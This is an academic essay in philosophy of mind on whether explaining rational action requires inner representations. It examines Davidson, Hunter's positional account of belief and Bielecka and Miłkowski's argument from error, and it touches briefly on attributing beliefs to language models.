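# Are Inner Representations Needed to Explain Rational Action? Belief in People and Artificial Agents

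## The question and the terms it needs

People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs, as in "She took her umbrella because she thought it would rain." Philosophers of mind and of action disagree about what has to be true of the woman for this explanation to be correct. Some hold that something inside her must represent rain. Others think it is enough that she tends to act, think and feel as people who expect rain do, whatever goes on in her head. The dispute also bears on rational action, which here means action that someone does for a reason, in light of how things are or how she takes them to be.

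Her expectation of rain cannot by itself explain why she took the umbrella. A woman who expected rain but liked getting wet, or who thought the umbrella had a hole in it, would have left it at home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) uses the same example to make the point that very different behaviour may result if the surrounding beliefs and desires change. So the explanation implicitly assumes that she wants to stay dry and believes that an umbrella will help.

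### The standard picture

The best-known account of how belief and desire combine comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson argued that whenever someone acts for a reason, she has a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believes that her action is of that kind. The pro attitude may be a desire, but it can also be a sense of duty, a taste or a passing whim. Davidson called the pair the primary reason. The woman with the umbrella favours actions that will keep her dry, and believes that taking the umbrella is one.

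A reason explains an action only under certain descriptions. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. His wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler, since he did not know he was doing that.

Davidson introduced causes to account for the word "because" in explanations of action. The woman may want to stay dry, expect rain and pick up the umbrella, yet be picking it up only because she promised to return it to her sister. Davidson held that the primary reason for an action is its cause, which distinguishes the reason she acted on from the reason she merely had. He defended this view partly by elimination, arguing that without a satisfactory alternative, only a causal account promised to explain how reasons connect with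 actions. That part of his defence depends on there being no satisfactory rival account.

One objection was that beliefs and desires are states, while causes are events. Davidson replied that people often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that the onset of a state (her noticing the clouds) is an event. He also denied that a causal explanation needs a law stated in the same terms. Someone who sees a rock break a window knows what broke it, even if they can't predict which blows break which windows.

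Many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of the debate, gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus so thoroughly that philosophers now often treat the causal view as obviously true.

The standard picture adds representation to the causal view. In *The Nature of Believing*, David Hunter describes the picture as merging two ideas, that believing is a form of representing and that beliefs play a causal role when people act on them. Together, they make a belief an item in the mind that is true or false and that works with desires to produce action. Hunter rejects both ideas, and he admits that few philosophers would accept the picture in so blunt a form. The two ideas should be kept separate because Davidson's 1963 paper argues only for the causal one, and nothing in it requires the woman to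 have a symbol for rain in her head.

### Belief, knowledge, disposition, representation

To believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not it is. In everyday English, "I believe so" often signals doubt, but philosophers use the word without that suggestion, so they would say that people believe they have heads. A person can also believe something without thinking about it at the time. Someone who expects rain tomorrow still expects it while asleep.

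Knowledge requires more than belief. She can believe that it is raining when it is not, but she cannot know it. Most philosophers treat knowledge as belief that is true and well founded and perhaps meets some further condition, though they disagree about what that condition is.

A disposition is a tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions. Sugar tends to dissolve in water, and it has that tendency even if it stays in a closed jar and never gets wet. People have dispositions too. A runner who can run a six-minute mile still has that disposition while she is sitting down.

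In this report, a representation is an inner state that stands for something and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. Frances Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical state that does the representing. The content is how that state represents the world as being, and it determines when the representation is accurate.

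Egan uses an adding machine as an illustration. Suppose that one physical state realises the numeral "2" and another realises "3", and that being in both causes the machine to enter a state that realises "5". One mapping links the physical states to numerals, which are the vehicles. A second links the numerals to numbers, which are the contents. The machine adds because, under the two mappings together, its causal transitions correspond to sums. The physical states cause these transitions, and the numbers play no causal part. If a belief is a representation and causes someone to reach for an umbrella, it does so through its vehicle, while its content makes it a belief about rain.

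Finding a vehicle therefore does not settle what it represents. A state in a frog's brain triggers the flick of its tongue, and philosophers who hope to derive its content from its biological function have variously proposed that it represents a fly, frog food, or a small dark moving thing. Egan thinks the answer depends on what the scientist wants to explain. "Fly" suits a study of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits a study of how its eyes work. She takes vehicles to be real but treats the assignment of content as partly a matter of convenience, a combination that Caitlin Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe as "uneasy bedfellows". Anyone who looks inside a system for its beliefs has to find the vehicles and then work out what they represent, and the second task may have no single correct result.

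### Four accounts of believing

Representationalists hold that to believe it will rain is to have a representation with that content that plays the right causal role. The role matters because someone who merely hopes for rain, or dreads it, also represents rain. Only the believer's representation is available as a premise, which she draws conclusions from and relies on when she plans. Representationalists disagree about the form these representations take. Some liken them to sentences in an inner language, and others to maps.

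Dispositionalists hold that to believe it will rain is to have the pattern of dispositions typical of someone who believes it. Such a person tends to take an umbrella, say "yes" when asked whether it will rain, and feel surprised by a clear sky. Eric Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, counts private feelings and inferences among these dispositions, along with outward behaviour. He takes no position on what in the head produces them.

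Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs best predict and make sense of its behaviour. If a neighbour boards up her windows, stocks up on food and makes certain phone calls, the simplest way to see a pattern in her actions is to suppose she believes a hurricane is coming. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson are the view's most prominent defenders. According to Dennett, having the belief is just fitting such a pattern. Both accepted that when two incompatible interpretations work equally well, there may be no fact about which is right, though many find this hard to accept.

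The fourth is Hunter's positional account. On this view, believing is a position that a person occupies, from which she can act, think and feel in light of some possibility, which is a way things are or could have been. The believer is right if things are that way. Hunter compares believing to being at a certain place, and denies that it is either an item inside the believer or one of her dispositions.

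### What believing is, what explains action, and what is inside

These accounts all answer the question of what believing consists in. That question is easy to confuse with two others: what a good explanation of an action must include, and what is actually inside a given person, animal or machine.

The explanation "She took her umbrella because it was raining" mentions the weather but no belief. Some philosophers regard it as shorthand. They argue that rain she didn't know about could not have made her do anything, so the full explanation must cite her believing or knowing that it was raining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* sets out a reply, associated with Jonathan Dancy, that her awareness of the rain may be a condition that has to hold for the rain to explain her action, without being part of the explanation. Similarly, a match will not light without oxygen,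 yet most people who explain a fire do not mention the air. The reply looks strongest when the agent is right about the facts, because if she only thought it was raining, there is no rain to cite.

In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Stephen Butterfill (2001) imagines that Ashwin buys lilies to cheer up Sarah, who likes lilies. Two camps can agree that Ashwin has a belief about this and that the belief is among the causes of his action, but still disagree about why Sarah's liking lilies belongs in the explanation. Those Butterfill calls Mentalists say it belongs there because Ashwin acts on a belief with that content. Those he calls Teleologists say it belongs there because of what the action is for. On one version of the Teleologists' view, which Butterfill takes from Ruth Millikan, Ashwin buys lilies because buying lilies has cheered people up before, and it did so because those people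 liked lilies. The Teleologist can then work out what Ashwin believes from the conditions under which his action would succeed.

What is inside a system is a separate question for neuroscientists and engineers. We can't learn from any definition of belief whether a particular brain contains a state that tracks the weather.

The questions are separate, so one person can consistently combine answers that would look odd to someone who had merged them. A neuroscientist who studies the woman with the umbrella could be a dispositionalist about belief, holding that her believing it is raining consists in a pattern of dispositions. He could also think that, when it is raining, "because it was raining" explains her action perfectly well. And he could discover a representation in her brain, a state that carries the information about rain and sets off the movement of her arm.

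Schwitzgebel thinks there is little evidence that every belief comes with a matching inner representation, but he allows that this might turn out to be true. He compares belief to extraversion. Suppose psychologists discovered a switch in the brain that was set to "E" in every extravert. The switch would help to explain why extraverts behave as they do, but being an extravert would still consist in the behaviour and feelings, not in having the switch. If that is right, discovering a representation inside a system does not refute dispositionalism. Failing to find one shows that the system has no beliefs only if representationalism is true.

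Davidson gave mixed answers. He held that beliefs cause actions, which is half of the standard picture, but he was an interpretationist about the nature of belief.

### Stored and tacit belief

Almost all adults believe that 1,003 is greater than 7, though hardly any have ever thought about it. If each belief were a separate entry in memory, they would also need entries for 1,004, 1,005, and so on without end, which no one's memory could hold.

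Representationalists usually respond by distinguishing explicit beliefs, whose content the mind has stored, from tacit (or implicit) beliefs, whose content it has not stored but can quickly derive from what it has. For example, an adult who has not stored the belief that 1,003 is greater than 7 can derive it at once from a stored way of comparing numerals. If the distinction is right, people should confirm what they have stored a little faster than what they must work out, which an experiment could test.

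Quickness of derivation comes in degrees, so the line between a tacit belief and a mere consequence of one's beliefs is blurred, even if the line between stored and unstored beliefs is sharp. That 1,003 equals 17 times 59 follows from arithmetic that most adults know, but it would be strange to say that they believed it all along. Representationalists who think in terms of maps have less trouble with this. A map of the solar system that shows eight planets also shows that there are fewer than nine, and fewer than ten, without extra entries.

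A harder kind of case is one in which the content can't be derived from anything stored. A chess program may bring its queen out early in game after game although no line of its code contains or implies that instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most philosophers would not credit any existing chess program with a belief about its queen, but that people could have habits of thought with the same structure. A representationalist who counts such habits as beliefs solely because of the pattern has come close to giving up representationalism. Dispositionalists can count them as beliefs without this difficulty, because they hold that believing consists in having such a pattern, but they have to say how much of a pattern is enough.

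### Why the question arises for machines

These questions now matter in practice because people talk about the beliefs of language models, which are neural networks that engineers train to continue text and usually train further to answer questions and to act. Users say that a chatbot believes a false rumour. Engineers say that a coding agent tried to open a file because it believed the file existed. Safety researchers want to know whether a model that states a falsehood is lying, which on the usual definition requires that it believe the statement is false. Some of the philosophers' accounts are harder to apply to machines than others. Stephen Downes (2025), commenting on Hunter's paper, takes it to describe how physical systems could act rationally without inner representations, but Hunter writes about people and cats, and remarks that the rational beings we are familiar with are all living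 things. Language models are easier to study in one respect than the woman with the umbrella, because engineers can record every number inside a model while it answers, then put it back in the same situation a thousand times with one detail changed.

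## A streetcar driver who acts on what she knows: believing as a position

Hunter gives the example of Jones, who drives the 504 streetcar in Toronto and knows that it stops at Garden Avenue. She brakes as she nears the corner. If a passenger asked why, she would probably say that there is a stop here, without mentioning her state of mind. On Hunter's account, the fact she cites can itself explain what she does. Knowing it puts her in a position to act, think and feel in light of it. She can plan her break around the stop, or be annoyed that it comes so soon after the last one.

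Suppose instead that she merely believes it. She may have guessed, or the stop may have moved to Fern and nobody told her. Hunter holds that she is still in position to act, but in light of a possibility that may or may not obtain. *Précis of On Believing*, a summary of his 2022 book, ties two features of belief to this idea: what Jones believes can make sense of what she does, and whether she is right depends only on whether the possibility obtains. Cases of error bring out the difficulty of saying how a possibility that does not obtain can explain anything.

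Davidson's explanation of Jones's braking would also cite a desire. Hunter holds the unusual view that to want something is just to lack a thing one needs in order to be good in some way, so a plant short of sun wants sun. Jones needs to stop where people are waiting if she is to be a good driver, and when she acts on that need she acts on one more thing she knows or believes. She can be wrong about what she needs and still act reasonably, like someone who salts her food because she mistakenly thinks she is short of salt. Hunter allows that beliefs about what would be good are a kind of "pro attitude" in Davidson's sense, but his explanation does not need a desire that acts as a force inside Jones.

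### Where the idea comes from

Hunter traces his view of knowledge back to Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle discussed a skater who keeps to the edge of a pond because he knows that the ice is thin, and claimed that "because he knows" involves a "quite different sense of 'because'" from "because he believes". Longworth (2025), in *Knowledge as a Capacity*, explains why Ryle might have thought so. Ryle took both verbs to be dispositional, but he thought that knowing is a capacity to get things right, while believing is only a tendency. For example, we say that a child can tell the time only when she regularly gets it right.

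That leaves open what someone with this capacity can do. Longworth follows John Hyman and Michael Kremer in reading Ryle as describing a capacity to act in a certain way, rather than to perform any particular act. The skater who knows that the ice is thin can skate, warn his friends or go home, and he can do each of these in light of that fact. Longworth admits that this goes a little beyond the text, since Ryle mentions only the skater's knowledge and never quite says that the thin ice itself explains what he does.

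Hyman turned the idea into a theory of knowledge in 1999 and defended it again in a 2015 book. He argued that to know a fact is to be able to do things for the reason that it is so. The best evidence for a link between knowledge and reasons of this kind is a case that Jennifer Hornsby devised. Edmund keeps to the edge of the pond because a normally reliable friend has told him that the ice in the middle is thin. The friend doesn't know whether it is and just wants to keep Edmund away from the middle. By luck, the ice really is thin. Edmund's belief is true and he had good grounds for it, yet it seems wrong to say that he kept to the edge because the ice was thin, since the state of the ice had nothing to do with what he did. Some philosophers, including John McDowell in his 2013 essay "Acting in the Light of a Fact", conclude that nobody can act in light of a fact without knowing it.

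Others dispute this. Hughes (2014), in *Is knowledge the ability to φ for the reason that p?*, describes cases where the fact causes the person's belief in a way that falls short of knowledge, and argues that she can still act for that reason. Dancy (2011), in *Acting in Ignorance*, goes further and holds that one can act for a reason that is false. Hyman's reply, *Acting for reasons* (2011), distinguishes a premise that someone's deliberation starts from, which may be false and which she need not believe, from a fact that guides her, which she has to know. This distinction eases the dispute with Dancy somewhat, but it does not answer Hughes, whose examples concern facts. If Hughes is right, being guided by a fact requires a suitable connection to it, and knowledge is the most familiar such connection but not the only one.

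The idea that the things people believe are possibilities comes from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). Stalnaker explained believing in terms of dispositions, an account Hunter rejects. Hunter also disagrees with Hyman more than his acknowledgements suggest. Hyman thinks that knowing something is having an ability, but Hunter denies that Jones gained any ability when she learned her route.

### Counting beliefs

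To show that believing is not representing, Hunter asks what kind of property believing is. Some properties are sortals, meaning that each instance is a thing. Being a chair is a sortal, so we can count the chairs in a room and ask whether this chair is the one that stood here yesterday. Other properties, such as being tall, are qualities. We can count the tall chairs, but we are then counting chairs, not "talls".

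Mental life includes both countable things and qualities. A person can have two aches at once, but Anthony Kenny pointed out that it is a mistake to ask how many senses of humour Oliver Cromwell had. Hunter adds that "one" is no better an answer than "five", because the question treats a quality as if it were a sortal, a kind of thing that can be counted.

He then asks how many believings Jones has that the 504 stops at Garden Avenue. She may have two reasons for believing it, but asking whether she has two believings of it, as she has two lungs, seems as confused as the question about Cromwell. The noun "belief" hides this because it can refer either to what someone believes or to her believing it. We can count the things Jones believes, such as that the car stops at Garden Avenue and that it stops at Fern, but that doesn't give us a number of believings. Similarly, if Ingrid owns twenty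 books, she has twenty possessions, but nothing could settle whether she is engaged in twenty ownings or in one owning of twenty books. Hunter puts believing in the same category as owning, as a condition that a person is in, with no further object inside her that is the believing.

If so, her believing is not the sort of thing that can be true or false. Hunter argues that it is not true even in a derivative way when what she believes is true, because states do not generally take on the features of their objects. Owning an exciting novel does not make the owning exciting, and a woman's weighing 60 kilograms is not even, although 60 is an even number.

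Hunter takes what Jones believes to be a possibility, the streetcar's stopping at Garden Avenue. Most philosophers would take it to be a proposition, which is true or false by its very nature and so might seem to bring representation back in. A possibility is a way for things to be. It obtains or fails to obtain, but it does not represent anything. All that remains of the idea of truth is that Jones herself is right or wrong.

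Hunter thinks it follows that no case of believing is better or worse, as a case of believing, than any other, just as Ingrid cannot own one book better than another. This conflicts with the common philosophical view that a false belief is defective as a belief. Jones ought to know her route because streetcar drivers ought to know their routes, and if her evidence is poor she should get more.

### What may still be in Jones's head

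This argument is a serious objection to a representationalist who thinks that Jones's believing is itself an inner sentence, true or false and located in her head. It does not refute representationalism as defined earlier, which says only that a believer *has* a suitable representation. By analogy, it makes no sense to count a dog's havings of fleas, but having fleas still consists in there being fleas on the dog, and the fleas can be counted. Similarly, Jones's believing might be a quality that cannot be counted and is neither true nor false, and still consist in her having an inner map that is accurate or inaccurate about the stops.

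Miriam Schleifer McCormick, one of three critics in a symposium on the book, raises a different objection. Portraits represent people without being true or false, so even if believing is neither true nor false, it might still represent. Hunter, in *Attitudes, Objects, and Norms*, his reply to all three, answers that portraits, maps and photographs are objects, while believing is a state. Someone can own an accurate map, but her owning it isn't accurate. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the state itself is like a picture, but a representationalist can still say that believing consists in having the map.

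Hunter claims that believing does not "essentially" involve representing. He says that neuroscientists might find representations in a person's brain whenever she believes something, and he is happy to leave the matter to them. Such a discovery about human brains would not refute his claim, any more than discovering that all Toronto streetcars run on electricity would show that a streetcar has to. He says that anyone who thinks believing *requires* representations needs to give a reason.

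Mark Richard, another of the critics, argues that something has to explain why Jones's belief is about Garden Avenue and not about Fern, and that a representation explains it. Hunter replies that there is nothing to explain. The property of believing that the car stops at Garden Avenue could not have been the property of believing that it stops at Fern, just as Jane's owning one record could not have been her owning another. A painting is different, because the same canvas might have been a portrait of somebody else.

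This seems right as a point about properties, but Richard can ask his question again about Jones. She might have believed that the car stops only at Fern. What is it about her this morning that makes it true that she believes it stops at Garden Avenue? Hunter grants that people could have believed other things and that something explains what they do believe. Jones's training explains how she came to have her belief, but not what difference the training left in her. That difference could be a stored representation or a changed pattern of dispositions. Hunter hasn't shown that the question is empty, though nothing in his argument requires the answer to be a representation.

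### George Eliot and Mary Evans

Mistakes about identity give a better reason for bringing in representations. Jane has read novels by George Eliot and has also heard of a woman called Mary Evans. She says that Eliot is not Evans. In fact "George Eliot" was Evans's pen name, and most philosophers agree that Evans could not have been someone other than herself. So if what people believe are possibilities, there seems to be no possibility for Jane to believe. A representationalist can say that Jane has two representations of one woman and has failed to connect them.

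Richard thinks there is something for Jane to believe, namely an epistemic possibility, which is his term for a state of affairs as someone grasps it in a particular way. Hunter responds with a test for such cases. A counterexample would need two people who differ in what they believe but agree about every contingent matter, or one person who changes her mind without changing it about anything contingent. Jane's case fails this test because, when she finds out the truth, she changes her mind about two contingent matters. She stops believing that the two names belong to two people, and she now believes that the world contained one woman with those names and life stories, not two. There could have been two such women, so what she believed before her discovery was a real possibility, though a general one.

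She lacked a particular pair of women to make that general possibility true. Hunter compares her to a driver who seems to see a puddle ahead on a hot road. The road, the sun and the other cars are really there, and seeing them helps sustain the illusion. Nobody says the driver saw a special kind of puddle. "There are no epistemic puddles," he writes, and he sees no need for epistemic possibilities either.

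This is a clever reply, and it may well work for Jane, but it implies that she doesn't believe quite what she says she believes. The problem is worse in arithmetic. Suppose one pupil thinks that 17 times 59 is 1,003 and another thinks it is 1,013. There is no possible situation in which the second pupil is right. On Hunter's view, the two must therefore also disagree about something contingent, such as what certain numerals stand for or what a careful calculator would write down. Perhaps they always do, but it is odd to think their disagreement amounts to this when each of them would say it is about a product. Hunter concedes that such cases are puzzling. He thinks they arise for any account that makes what there is to believe an objective matter, and that such an account is worth accepting despite them.

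### New reasons without new powers

Hunter now has two arguments against identifying belief with dispositions, which might seem the obvious alternative to representations. In 2008 he used dispositions himself to explain puzzles about first-person belief, judging by an abstract on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work.

Location is neither an event nor a disposition, and Hunter thinks the same is true of believing. Jones believes things about her route while she is asleep, so her believing isn't an event in her consciousness, but that is a bad reason to conclude that it is a disposition. When Hunter took his watch to Tucson, being there was not an event in the watch's consciousness, and the watch did not acquire a new power when it landed in Arizona.

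When Tamar arrives in London from Toronto, she can walk along Regent Street, and she is more likely to ride the tube than she was at home. Being in London gives her an opportunity to use a capacity to walk that she already had. In the same way, Jones could brake before she knew about Garden Avenue. Learning the route gave her a reason to brake there, and since she is reasonable, she is now more likely to do it. Hunter therefore accepts that believing affects what people are likely to do, but he attributes this to the reasons they have.

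Hunter's analogy with location is weaker when there are two drivers. Suppose Jones drives a stretch of track, and then a trainee drives it who has the same skills and concern for passengers but thinks that the next stop is Fern. Jones brakes and the trainee doesn't. Ordinarily, when two things behave differently in the same circumstances, we say that they differ in their dispositions. The case of Tamar in London and Tamar in Toronto isn't parallel, because her circumstances differ. Hunter could answer that what each driver takes to be so is part of her circumstances, in a broad sense that includes the reasons she has in view. But a dispositionalist would count it as part of the driver, and an analogy with location can't show who is right.

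His other argument concerns how a belief shows itself. Ryle wrote that to believe the ice is dangerously thin is, among other things, to be prone to skate warily, to shudder and to warn other skaters. Hunter objects that wary skating is an exercise of the capacity to skate, and reveals a belief about the ice only if the skater is wary because, as he sees it, the ice is thin. He might be wary because his ankle hurts. The same goes for assertion, which many philosophers treat as the clearest sign of belief. Someone may say "the ice is thin" because he is rehearsing a play. Hunter concludes that believing something does not consist in being disposed to do, think or feel any particular thing, and that we find out what people believe by working out why they act.

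This is a strong objection to anyone who defines belief by a list of acts. But a dispositionalist can put the "why" into the disposition. She can say that to believe the ice is thin is to be disposed to do whatever one does *for the reason that* the ice is thin, when it matters. That disposition is close to the capacity that Longworth finds in Ryle's account of knowledge, and Hunter's skater is not a counterexample to this version. Wimmer (2021), in *Belief does not entail a reasoning disposition*, rejects a related claim that many philosophers accept, that someone who believes a thing must be disposed to treat it as true in her reasoning. Still, the claim shows that dispositionalists can appeal to more than outward behavior such as wary skating. Hunter has to rely on Tamar and the watch to argue against these versions.

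Hunter announces one more argument in a footnote to his replies. He writes that reasons are personal in a way that beliefs are not, and that the dispositional view conflicts with this. He does not develop the point there, and the posted draft of *The Nature of Believing* does not contain it. He may have in mind cases like this one. Jones and a passenger both believe that the car stops at Garden Avenue, but this belief gives her a reason to brake and him a reason to pick up his bag. If so, dispositionalists can answer him, since they already hold that what a belief disposes someone to do depends on her other beliefs and on what she wants.

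### Hope, fear and guidance

Daniel Drucker, the third critic in the symposium, doubts that believing can be so unlike other states of mind. He points out in *Attitudes as Positions* that beliefs, hopes and fears are all about something, that people can reason their way to each and express each in words, and that each has its own standard. Danger makes fear reasonable, and truth does something similar for belief. It would be a strange coincidence if nothing in the nature of these states explained the similarities. Yet the positional account of belief does not carry over to the other states. A woman who fears that her house will flood does not take it to be flooding, so she can't act in light of the flood as if it were a fact.

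She could perhaps act on the mere possibility, but Drucker argues that the fear would add nothing. Someone with good reason to fear a flood can sensibly move her furniture upstairs even if she feels no fear. But until she believes that the water is rising, she can't properly use that as a reason for anything, however good her evidence.

Hunter accepts the contrast but denies that belief resembles fear and hope. He says that fears and hopes are responses to reasons, whereas to believe is to have reasons to respond to. People can use what they believe as a premise in reasoning, but nobody uses a hope that way. The standards also differ. Someone can fear a snake for the reason that it is dangerous, but she can't come to believe a claim for the reason that it is true, because if she knows it is true, she already believes it. Hunter's argument is the stronger one on this point, and it is supported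 by Drucker's own view that people can sensibly take precautions against things they do not fear.

Suspicion is harder to distinguish from belief, since it seems to be belief with less confidence. Drucker notes that someone who only suspects a thing does not yet take it as a fact to act on. Hunter answers that to suspect something is to believe it more likely than not, so a suspicious person acts in light of a likelihood. That threshold looks too high. A detective with five suspects may suspect the gardener most while thinking it more likely that one of the other four did it. Hunter could lower the threshold and say the detective believes there is a fair chance it was the gardener, and the rest of his reply would still hold.

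Drucker's most important challenge concerns the phrase "in light of". In his example, he is in position to return a library book when he has it with him and is standing at the slot, so that circumstances won't stop him. But being in position in this sense isn't enough for acting in light of a reason, because the reason also has to guide the person and help determine whether she acts at all. Drucker leaves open whether this takes an inner representation of the possibility, but he suspects that people are tempted to ask too little of guidance because they want to avoid such representations.

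Cases of forgetting support his view. Longworth observes that people sometimes can't recall something they know, and that it then can't serve as their reason. Imagine that Jones, tired at the end of a shift, drives past the Garden Avenue stop and remembers it at the next corner. She knew about the stop all along, but nothing brought that knowledge to bear on her driving. When she does brake for the stop, something must take her from being in a position to act on the fact to acting on it. It might be a stored map, a trained habit, or just the sight of the shelter.

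Hunter has no objection if "determine" means only that Jones acted on a reason she had, but he disagrees if it means that the reason, or her belief in it, caused her to act. He admits that his book offers no account of how a person comes to act in light of how things are. He grants that this "may sound like a cheat", and says he isn't sure what such an account would have to explain. He often suspects that freedom is beyond our understanding.

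The most serious gap in Hunter's account is that it doesn't explain how reasons lead to action, which is the problem Davidson began with. Suppose that Jones knows about the stop but brakes there because a child has run onto the track. She has two reasons to brake, and Davidson could identify the one she acted on as the one that caused her to brake. Hunter says that her belief shows itself in her acting *because* the car stops here, so his account relies on the "because" that Davidson was trying to explain. Hunter can reject Davidson's explanation without having another, but that leaves unanswered the part of Davidson's case that said nobody had a satisfactory alternative.

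### Rational beings, plants and a cat

The account also seems circular. It explains believing as a position that a rational being can be in, but many philosophers hoped to explain rationality in terms of having beliefs. Hunter has some sympathy with this complaint. He does not define rationality, and he says that believers and rational beings are the same beings. He admits that he has begged the question from the point of view of someone who wants to build rationality out of simpler capacities.

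He replies that this project may rest on a mistake. It assumes that believing is a capacity, which he has already argued against, or at least the product of one. Against the second possibility, he says that people can be in various places, but it doesn't follow that being somewhere always results from exercising a capacity to be somewhere. Travel changes where a person is, so it presupposes that she is already somewhere. In the same way, inference changes what a person believes, so it presupposes that she already believes something. He doesn't object to the different project of finding out how creatures made of muscle and bone came to be able to act in light of facts. He thinks his account clarifies what scientists would be trying to explain.

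That defence is reasonable so long as everyone agrees about which beings are rational, as they do with people. Hunter's other examples show how he would treat plants and animals. Plants send their roots deeper in a drought, and he is willing to call them agents and to say that they want water. But he thinks they know and believe nothing, and that a plant turning towards the sun does not do so in light of the fact that it needs more sun. His cat, by contrast, can usually tell when there is food in her bowl, though she is sometimes wrong. When she is hungry she runs to the bowl, and it seems to him that her reason for running is that she is hungry. He finds it difficult to put her beliefs into words because, he thinks, human concepts draw finer distinctions than she can.

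So the line falls between responding to a condition and acting in light of it. Responding is not enough, since plants do it, and language is not required. Hunter gives examples on either side but no test, and in the cat's case he offers little more than how things seem to him. He gives no argument that would persuade someone who thought the cat was a more complicated plant.

Hunter does not consider whether a machine could believe or want anything. Suppose the transit company fits the 504 with a device that applies the brakes whenever the wheels pass a marker buried at Garden Avenue. The device responds to the stop reliably, as roots respond to dry soil, but by the standard Hunter applies to plants, that would not be enough for belief. It could more easily count as wanting something, since things of many kinds can be good or bad of their kind. Drucker remarks that on Hunter's view even a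 chair can want something, and by the same reasoning a brake that needs oil would want oil.

To be classed with the cat, the device would have to brake for the reason that there is a stop here, and it would have to be capable of being wrong about that, which takes more than faulty wiring. It might also need some grasp of what it was doing. Hunter holds that anyone who acts rationally knows at least something about what she is doing and why, though he doesn't explain how much of this he expects of a cat. He does not make life a condition of being rational, so his account leaves open whether machines could qualify. To tell whether a more elaborate braking system belonged with the cat, an engineer would need some independent way of distinguishing a reason from a trigger.

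## Waiting for a cancelled bus: rational action that rests on an error

Alice, a university student, wants to catch the bus to campus. Her stop has no timetable, but she remembers that the bus usually comes at 9:05, so she sits down to wait. She hasn't heard that the company cancelled the service the day before. No bus will come, but it is reasonable for her to wait. Bielecka and Miłkowski use her case in *Representationalism and Rationality* to argue that rational agents must have representations. They think that if we could not ascribe a false belief to Alice, we might have to conclude that she was irrational to wait.

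On their account, Alice is instrumentally rational if she chooses means that suit her goals. She does not have to deliberate or find the best possible plan, and she can act from habit. A rational agent does not need language either. Their other example is a dog that searches the garden for a bone its owner has already taken away.

### The five steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent is instrumentally rational.
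2. If she is instrumentally rational and represents her situation accurately enough, she chooses means that are likely to achieve her goals.
3. Sometimes she chooses means that are unlikely to achieve them.
4. On those occasions, either she is not instrumentally rational or she does not represent her situation accurately enough.
5. Since she is instrumentally rational, she does not represent her situation accurately enough.

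This argument is valid provided that steps 1 and 3 concern the same occasion, since someone who is usually rational may sometimes act irrationally. But its conclusion, that Alice fails to represent her situation accurately, would also be true if she represented nothing at all. Bielecka and Miłkowski need her to have an inaccurate representation, and the five steps don't show that she has one.

A footnote makes this worse by treating step 2 as a material conditional, the logician's "if", which is false only when the "if" part is true and the "then" part is false. Someone who thinks that nobody represents anything believes that the "if" part is never true, so she has to accept step 2, and she can readily accept the conclusion too.

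Step 2 also needs some revision. A patient may choose an operation with a one in ten chance of success because every alternative is worse. She is rational and understands her situation perfectly, but the means she has chosen will probably fail. Bielecka and Miłkowski could say instead that such an agent chooses means at least as promising as any others open to her. They also have to say what "likely" is relative to. If it is relative to the agent's evidence, step 3 is false of Alice, because her evidence made it likely that waiting would get her to campus. So it has to be relative to the facts, including the cancellation. Representing the situation "accurately enough" must then include representing whatever facts would have changed her plan, which protects step 2 from counterexamples but makes it not very informative.

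The argument therefore depends mainly on the example. Alice went to that stop at that time and is looking up the road, and the simplest explanation is that she thinks a bus is on its way, not just that she missed the news of the cancellation. Bielecka and Miłkowski appeal to this kind of simplicity when they answer their critics. It is a good reason to ascribe a false belief to her, but philosophers who reject representationalism also ascribe false beliefs.

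### Finding out that one is wrong

Agents also differ in what they can do after a mistake. Jerry Fodor, whom Bielecka and Miłkowski quote, compared Macbeth with a frog. The frog snaps at both flies and small metal pellets, and cannot tell them apart. Macbeth sometimes starts at the mere appearance of a dagger, but Fodor thought that he, unlike the frog, was "in a position to recover".

This helps with the problem of what the frog's inner state represents. If the frog learned to leave pellets alone after swallowing a few, we would have some reason to think that its state had represented food, and that it had been mistaken. Macbeth can give us a similar reason. When he reaches for the dagger and his hand closes on nothing, he concludes that he was mistaken. He must have taken a dagger to be there, and not just the appearance of one, because he would have been right about the appearance. Alice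 can also notice that something is wrong, and by half past nine she will be checking her phone.

A critic can accept all this and still deny that anything in Alice's head carries the content of her belief. Bielecka and Miłkowski therefore offer another argument, about what they call the subpersonal level, the subsystems into which a theory divides a person. They begin with mistakes that people correct without noticing them. In the experiments they cite, researchers mask a signal so that participants are unaware of it, yet the participants adapt by holding back certain responses. Suppose Bob does badly at such a task and then improves, without being able to say why. We can't explain his failure by anything he believed about the signal. Bielecka and Miłkowski conclude that mechanisms inside him misrepresented the situation and later came to represent it better. Since these mechanisms work by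 processing physical states, the representations must have vehicles.

This argument replaces "she is rational" with "his mechanisms work properly", but it has the same gap as the earlier one. Bob's mechanisms might have failed to represent the situation adequately because they represented nothing, and then improved by some cruder kind of adjustment. Bielecka and Miłkowski recognize that cruder kinds exist. They think the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed, responds to changes in speed without representing it, because no part of the governor is sensitive to whether its own reading is accurate. A controller that compared two independent speed gauges and corrected for a faulty one could qualify as representing speed.

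That is a useful test, but they don't show that the mechanism behind Bob's improvement passes it. They appeal to a theorem that the best possible controller of a system must contain a model of it, but they admit that having such a model is not enough for representation either. They also say they have not argued that a person needs subpersonal representations to be rational. The argument from learning is meant only to show that such representations exist and can occur without a matching belief. Even if it succeeds, it doesn't settle whether *Alice's* belief about the bus has a vehicle. Its conclusion is much weaker than the paper's opening claim that fallible rational agents must have representations with causally relevant vehicles.

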